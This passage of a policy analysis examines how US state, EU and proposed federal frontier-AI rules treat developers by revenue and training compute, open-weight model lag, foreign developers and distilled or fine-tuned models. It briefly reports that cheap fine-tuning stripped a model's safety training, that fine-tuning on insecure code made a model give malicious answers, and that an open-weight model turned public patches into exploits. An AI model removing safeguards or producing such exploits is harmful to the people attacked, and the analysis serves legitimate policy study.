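| SpaceX's AI division | Over $10 billion with its parent (est.) | At least 4.6 × 10^26 (est., for Grok-3) | All | All | Probably the top tier |
| Amazon | About $717 billion | 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^25 for Ergo (est.); not published for others | All if any Amazon model has passed 10^26, otherwise none | All, for any model above 10^25 | Probably the top tier if it has passed 10^26, otherwise outside |

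Only SpaceX clearly has the full duties everywhere. For most of the others, that depends on compute figures they haven't published.

### Laboratories with much funding and little revenue

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October to build open-weight models in the United States, and Thinking Machines had raised about the same amount a few months earlier. All three could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs roughly $100 million.

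They could probably find the chips, too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips then in operation worldwide were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. About 25,000 H100s, or 1/640 of that total, would perform 10^26 operations in three months at half their peak speed.

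Suppose Safe Superintelligence has already done such a run. California would require almost nothing of it beyond reporting incidents and not punishing whistleblowers. The basic report is due only when a developer releases a new or modified model, so a laboratory that releases nothing doesn't have to publish one. It would also be exempt from summarizing the risks from internal use, the most relevant duty for a company that doesn't release its models. The EU's rules generally start to apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market. The FRONTIER Act would cover a model that is only "used" in commerce, but its revenue floor would keep the laboratory in the lowest tier.

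Safe Superintelligence is the strongest example against a revenue test, but the example is still hypothetical because outsiders can't tell how capable the company's models are or how much compute they took to train. A spending test might not cover the company either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold is $1 billion a year, and a company that has raised $3 billion in total could stay below that for several years.

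### Mistral

Mistral, the best-known European developer of open-weight models, has duties in the EU and probably none under the American state laws. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at about 2.1 × 10^25 training FLOP, which is about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the states'. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer ones have no grace period.

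Mistral reported early in 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million, so its 2025 sales were probably well below $500 million. It hoped to exceed €1 billion in 2026. If it did, it would lose any revenue exemption in January 2027, but this would matter in California, New York or Illinois only if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese startup Moonshot. It has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of the company's Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The state laws would therefore count the compute used for both the original and the further training.

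The total is almost certainly below the state threshold. The model uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. The usual rule of thumb then gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × training tokens

Moonshot would have needed to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. Developers of large open-weight models have typically reported using between 15 and 40 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and a generous estimate of 50 trillion gives 3.1 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning would add to this, but it would need more than twice as much compute as the initial training to raise even the higher figure above 10^26.

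Moonshot probably isn't a frontier developer under California law, so its revenue is irrelevant. Judging by its published figures, the same is true of DeepSeek. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's newer models are larger, but they would need about 30 times V3's compute to reach the state threshold.

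DeepSeek's revenue is also hard to establish. In early 2025 it calculated that one day's use of its models would bring in about $562,000, or $205 million a year, if every user paid full price. It said its real income was much lower.

### AI units inside large groups

The rule that counts affiliates' revenue matters most for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok-3 is well above the compute threshold in every law, but the company's own AI sales in 2025 were reportedly only a few hundred million dollars. Without the rule, one of the developers with the most computing power in the world might have been exempt from most state duties.

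The rule applies to control exercised "directly or indirectly", in the words of an Illinois General Assembly bill, so it covers SpaceX whether or not xAI remains a separate legal entity. In future years, the rent from one contract would be enough on its own to exceed the states' revenue threshold. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, 30 times the threshold, for xAI's first large data centre and part of its second. This rent counts as gross revenue, although it doesn't measure how many people use Grok.

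Amazon has far more revenue, but whether it has frontier duties also depends on how much compute it has used to train a model. Its open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active. Training Ergo with more than 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 300 trillion tokens, so the state laws almost certainly don't treat it as a frontier model. Amazon may have trained a different model above that threshold, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Amazon's in-house frontier work. If Amazon has trained such a model, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, but the framework wouldn't have to cover Ergo.

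### How far behind they are

These gaps matter less if the developers outside the rules are far behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

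On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag depends partly on the measurement date. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that.

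Other measures give different results. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model came second on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index in October. It scored 55 points, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. On its own index of general capabilities, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

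The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Epoch's estimate doesn't contradict Raschka's three months, because the two describe different models, dates and skills.

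Both figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A model can do well on a public test because similar questions were in its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. The leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with those models, which would make the true gap longer.

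A criminal could do damage with a model six months behind the frontier. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 per release. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

The lag gives regulators a short but useful warning. If the largest developers discover and report a new danger, the state has perhaps three to seven months before a model that anyone can download poses the same danger. California lets large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, so a summary describing the danger could arrive at about the same time as an open-weight model that poses it.

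### Foreign developers

On paper, the EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, though open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. If K3.1 Pro took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Moonshot has the same frontier duties as Google, unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

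Those duties can be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models from other websites.

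The European Commission would face the same limits. It can fine a developer, but may struggle to collect from one with no property in the EU. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. This works for an app or a paid service, but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro in US dollars at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. A company that wants European and American business customers has much more reason to publish a safety framework than one that only gives its weights away, and a framework costs little compared with training the model.

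American law would have similar trouble with Chinese developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems broad enough to include a Chinese company with American customers. It also counts releasing a frontier model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would need to publish a new report. But a Chinese developer whose best model is below 10^26 FLOP would have no obligations under the bill.

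The United States relies more on restricting the supply of chips, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but some chips get past the restrictions. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

The state laws' duties add only a few percent to the cost of a large training run, so opponents of frontier rules have a weak case when they argue that these laws handicap American companies while Chinese ones escape. The objection would be serious against a slow licensing system. Exempting small American companies also wouldn't make Moonshot any easier to regulate.

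### Whether other law fills the gap

Supporters of exemptions reply that many other laws still apply to companies exempt from frontier rules. Fraud and hacking are crimes for companies of every size, and people can sue over negligence. The export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June don't depend on a company's revenue. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models below the 10^25 threshold generally still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, even if they give the model away.

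Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but they don't say whether this includes small developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability gives a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank a good reason to be careful, but it gives less reason to a company with few assets, which could not pay for a catastrophe anyway.

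Most of this law applies after somebody has been hurt, and the copyright rules have little to do with catastrophic risk. None of it gives the state the early information that a safety framework or risk assessment would.

Small frontier developers still have the basic duties, which is a fair defense of the revenue test. But developers whose models fall below 10^26 FLOP don't have even those duties, and the best open-weight models are probably in that group. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't change this. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work, according to Ripon Advance.

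Lowering the states' compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring Mistral and probably Moonshot under the rules. It would also make the revenue test much more important. Based on its 2025 sales, Mistral would owe only the basic duties, making it the first developer known to be exempt from the other duties because of the revenue test.

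## How the rules treat distilled and fine-tuned models

Even a much lower compute threshold would miss some capable models, because their developers build on the abilities of models that others trained. Suppose a startup with no sales uses $1 million of computing to train a small model on the answers of one that cost $200 million. The small model's training takes about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the state threshold, so the startup falls below both the compute and revenue thresholds even though most of its model's ability came from the larger one. New York wrote a clause for this case in 2025 but repealed it before it took effect.

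### Three ways to build on an existing model

Fine-tuning requires the original model's weights or a service through which the owner runs the extra training. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's capabilities, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is still very capable after a fine-tuning run of 10^22 FLOP.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own flagship models into cheaper versions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples. A developer that owns the teacher can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, and adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

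loss = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)

Here p(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, q(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives 60% to "rises" and 30% to "grows", the student learns that both words fit and that "rises" fits better.

A company that distils a competitor's model usually sees only the finished text, not the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, so it learns less from each answer and has to collect more of them. It probably also doesn't know how much compute the competitor used to train the model, which matters if its own legal duties depend on that figure.

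One model can be both fine-tuned and distilled. A startup might download an open-weight model from one company and fine-tune it on answers from another company's model.

### How much ability distillation transfers

In the best-known early case, in January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and the fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored 47.0%. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

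If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the larger student was trained on each one twice, the extra training took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9), or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. This much compute costs roughly $1,500.

In early 2025, a team led from Stanford University fine-tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and cost about $20 in rented computing. Afterward, the model solved 15 out of 30 AIME problems, up from 8.

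Alibaba's own comparison that year is a harder case for a compute test, because the better model had the lower compute total. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours to bring a model with 8 billion parameters to 67.6% on the same contest. Distillation from larger Alibaba models took 1,800 chip-hours and reached 74.4%.

All of these results are in mathematics, where the teacher's correct answers are easy to pick out. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well but hardly improved on tasks the examples didn't cover. Copying may therefore transfer a narrow skill better than general knowledge.

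Distillation saves compute mainly because the teacher model already exists. Apple researchers found in 2025 that a developer who would have to train a teacher just to make one student should generally train the student directly instead.

### Reports of copying by competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek staff had reached its models through disguised third-party routes.

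The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge about R1 the year before, in the review file published with its *Nature* paper. It told referees that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies and want tighter controls on China, so they have a reason to describe the copying as important. Their counts also don't show how much ability the copiers gained. If each exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that developers of large open-weight models report using at the low end. So copying can't have replaced ordinary training, but it could have supplied a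 valuable part of the later training, since the Stanford team needed only 1,000 answers to improve a model at mathematics.

The copying would also have been cheap. At $20 per million tokens, roughly the price of Claude Opus 5.5's output, 32 billion tokens would cost $640,000.

### Whether safeguards survive

Safeguards often don't survive distillation or fine-tuning. In 2023, researchers removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. In *The RAISE Act*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes a study he contributed to, which fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code for about $25. The model began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

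A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and whoever trains it can leave them out. Many companies also run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Distillation doesn't copy these filters because they aren't part of the model. A student model can therefore be less capable than its teacher model but easier to misuse.

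### Five rules for derived models

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning in the most detail. Its final version treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and gave the developer's duties to whoever did the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the copy was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it didn't pose an unreasonable risk. At current prices 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have mattered only after computing became three times cheaper. The bill had no equivalent rule for a separate model trained on a covered model's answers.

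New York's original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a smaller model distilled from one of these. The distilled model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" and a compute cost of its own above $5 million.

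The clause had several gaps:

- It covered only "supervised" learning, so it might have missed a student trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge.
- It counted only compute for the final training run, so money paid to a competitor for its model's answers would not have counted.
- A student's own students were exempt, because the teacher had to meet the 10^26 test itself.
- It did not cover a student as large as its teacher.

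The current laws in California and New York have no distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's wording in adding the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the compute for the original run. If a startup uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the total is 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP and the result is a frontier model.

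The startup probably still isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used only 10^24 FLOP. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise tells each organisation to check its own training against the threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to assess whether the law covers them.

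Under this wording, one student could also be a frontier model while another of the same size, cost and ability is not. Some developers make a student by deleting parts of the teacher and then training what remains to imitate the original. That looks like a modification of "a preceding foundation model", so the teacher's compute should count. If the developer starts with a blank model instead, the teacher's compute should not count.

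The July text of the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act (*Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) uses almost the same count, but with the wording "other substantial modification". The bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which makes little sense in a count of training operations. Its definition of a developer is also less clear than the states' definitions about whether the compute must be the developer's own. A company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model would have more reason to worry under this bill than under California's law.

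Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that limit is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $67 million of computing. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is instead a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3.3 million. Few developers publish their training compute, so a startup could become the provider of a new model with a twentieth of the fine-tuning compute.

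The one-third rule covers modifications, so it doesn't seem to apply to a student model trained from scratch. The Commission's rule on synthetic data is more relevant to such a model. It counts the compute used to generate private training data, but apparently not the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

### Why New York dropped its clause

Law firms disagreed about whether the distillation clause survived, mostly because they wrote at different times. In January 2026, before the amendment passed, Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) expected the clause to remain, combined with the new $500 million revenue test, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) described the $5 million clause as part of the law. Cooley, writing after the governor signed the amendment on 27 March, says the amendment removed the clause.

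Cooley is right. The amendment repeals the whole article that contained the clause and replaces it with one that defines a frontier model by compute alone. The old article never took effect.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that Governor Kathy Hochul didn't publicly explain why she wanted California's text. They think it was probably because California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. In her signing memo, quoted by DWT, Hochul complained that the original bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", but this complaint doesn't single out distillation.

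Lapowsky (2025), *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, quotes an anonymous source who took a harsher view, saying "They just let China off the hook," since the clause was meant to cover companies like DeepSeek. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, told The Cognitive Revolution that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, though it might not have covered the model that first made the company famous. He thought the teacher model, OpenAI's o1, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

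The source probably overstates the loss. The original law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. A company that only distilled models would have needed about 18 runs of that size, each using a teacher trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, before the law applied to it. The clause also would not have covered models distilled from teachers below that compute threshold. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it.

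The original law also required a large developer's safety protocol to include testing whether someone could modify its model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law doesn't specifically require this. This may be the bigger loss for regulating copying, because the requirement applied to companies that New York could easily identify.

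### One student under five rules

Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its owner has $5 billion in yearly revenue. A student model is trained from scratch with 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. The table shows how the rules would treat the student if the teacher's owner trained it, and if a startup with no other large models did.

| Rule | The owner trains the student | A startup trains the student |
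|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Student not covered; duties for the teacher continue | No duties |
| New York's original law | Student not a frontier model, because it cost less than $5 million; duties for the teacher continue | No duties |
| California's SB 53 | Student not a frontier model; duties for the teacher continue | No frontier duties |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models; frontier duties if the count with synthetic data exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the student is capable enough | The same |
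| FRONTIER Act, July version | Student not a frontier model; duties for the teacher continue | No duties |

None of the American rules covers the student, whoever trains it. Under New York's original clause, a larger student that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $6 million would have been a frontier model. Training it would have added duties for the teacher's owner, which had already spent $200 million on the teacher. If the startup had trained it instead, it would still have had no duties, because it would have spent only $6 million in total.

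Whether a student model exceeds the EU's threshold depends on how its developer made the training data. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters is trained with 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 5.6 trillion tokens, all generated by the teacher. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generating them takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5.6 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 3.2 × 10^24, well below the threshold. But the Commission also counts discarded samples. If the developer kept only one answer in five, generation would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, most of it for discarded answers, and the student would exceed the threshold.

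A startup would have trouble with this calculation because it would have to guess the teacher's size. It also probably couldn't afford the data. At $20 per million tokens, 5.6 trillion tokens would cost about $110 million. A developer copying a model is more likely to start with an open-weight model and buy a few billion tokens, which adds almost nothing to the compute counted under the law.

The owner's case reveals a larger gap in California's law. A company could train one very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell only its students. If each student were trained from scratch and stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the company would never have to publish a release report. If its revenue were more than $500 million, it would still have to cover the teacher in its safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. A company with less revenue would have neither duty.

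### Who should owe the duties

Lawmakers could give a student model the same legal status as its teacher. That rule would be simple to apply to a company that distils its own model, but much harder to apply to anyone else. Without a minimum cost, the model from the Stanford team's $20 fine-tuning run would have counted as a frontier model if its teacher had been one. A startup that trained on text from the web might also have used a frontier model's answers without knowing it. A $5 million minimum, like New York's, would exempt nearly all academics and most startups, but it would also exempt the cheap student model in the example.

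A rule could also add the teacher's compute to the student's. This gives much the same result when the teacher is already above the threshold, but strange results when it isn't. A student of two teachers that each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have a total above 1.2 × 10^26, although neither teacher is a frontier model. Academics and startups would also need compute figures that the teachers' developers keep secret. Without them, they might avoid using the best models as teachers, or pay more for advice than for training.

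Testing what the student model can do avoids these problems, since it doesn't matter where the ability came from, but testing can be expensive. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a $5,000 benchmark adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 million training run, while a $500,000 evaluation adds 50%. Startups and most university laboratories could afford the benchmark, but few could afford the full evaluation. Either a public body would have to run it for them, or lawmakers would have to accept that some student models go untested.

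Lawmakers could also place the duty on the original developer, as SB 1047 did for lightly fine-tuned copies. Academics and startups would then have no paperwork, but they might have fewer models to build on. A developer responsible for what others do with its model has a reason to withhold the weights and to block customers whose requests look like copying, including some researchers. A lighter version would require the developer to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning before it releases the weights. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step towards this by requiring a new report when a developer releases weights or enables a new kind of fine-tuning.

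The original developer can't reliably stop a determined competitor from distilling its model, but it may be the first to notice. The state laws don't require it to report the distillation. A critical safety incident can include the theft of a model's weights if someone is hurt, but distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. New York could probably require such reports without new legislation, because its oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

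The best rule probably depends on whether the same company trained both the teacher and the student. A company that distils its own frontier model should cover the student in the same safety framework, since it already has the staff, the test methods and the teacher's results. That would close California's gap without adding costs for academics and startups. For students of other companies' models, a cheap capability screen that applies only above a modest cost threshold seems fairer than a rule based on the teacher's compute.

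Universities would need some protection under any of these rules except one that puts the duty on the original developer. New York's original law exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, wherever they were. The amended law exempts only those in New York State and the state's Empire AI research consortium, and California has no such exemption. These limits hardly matter while a frontier model costs $100 million to train, but they would matter a great deal if a student model could count as a frontier model after a training run that costs a few thousand dollars.
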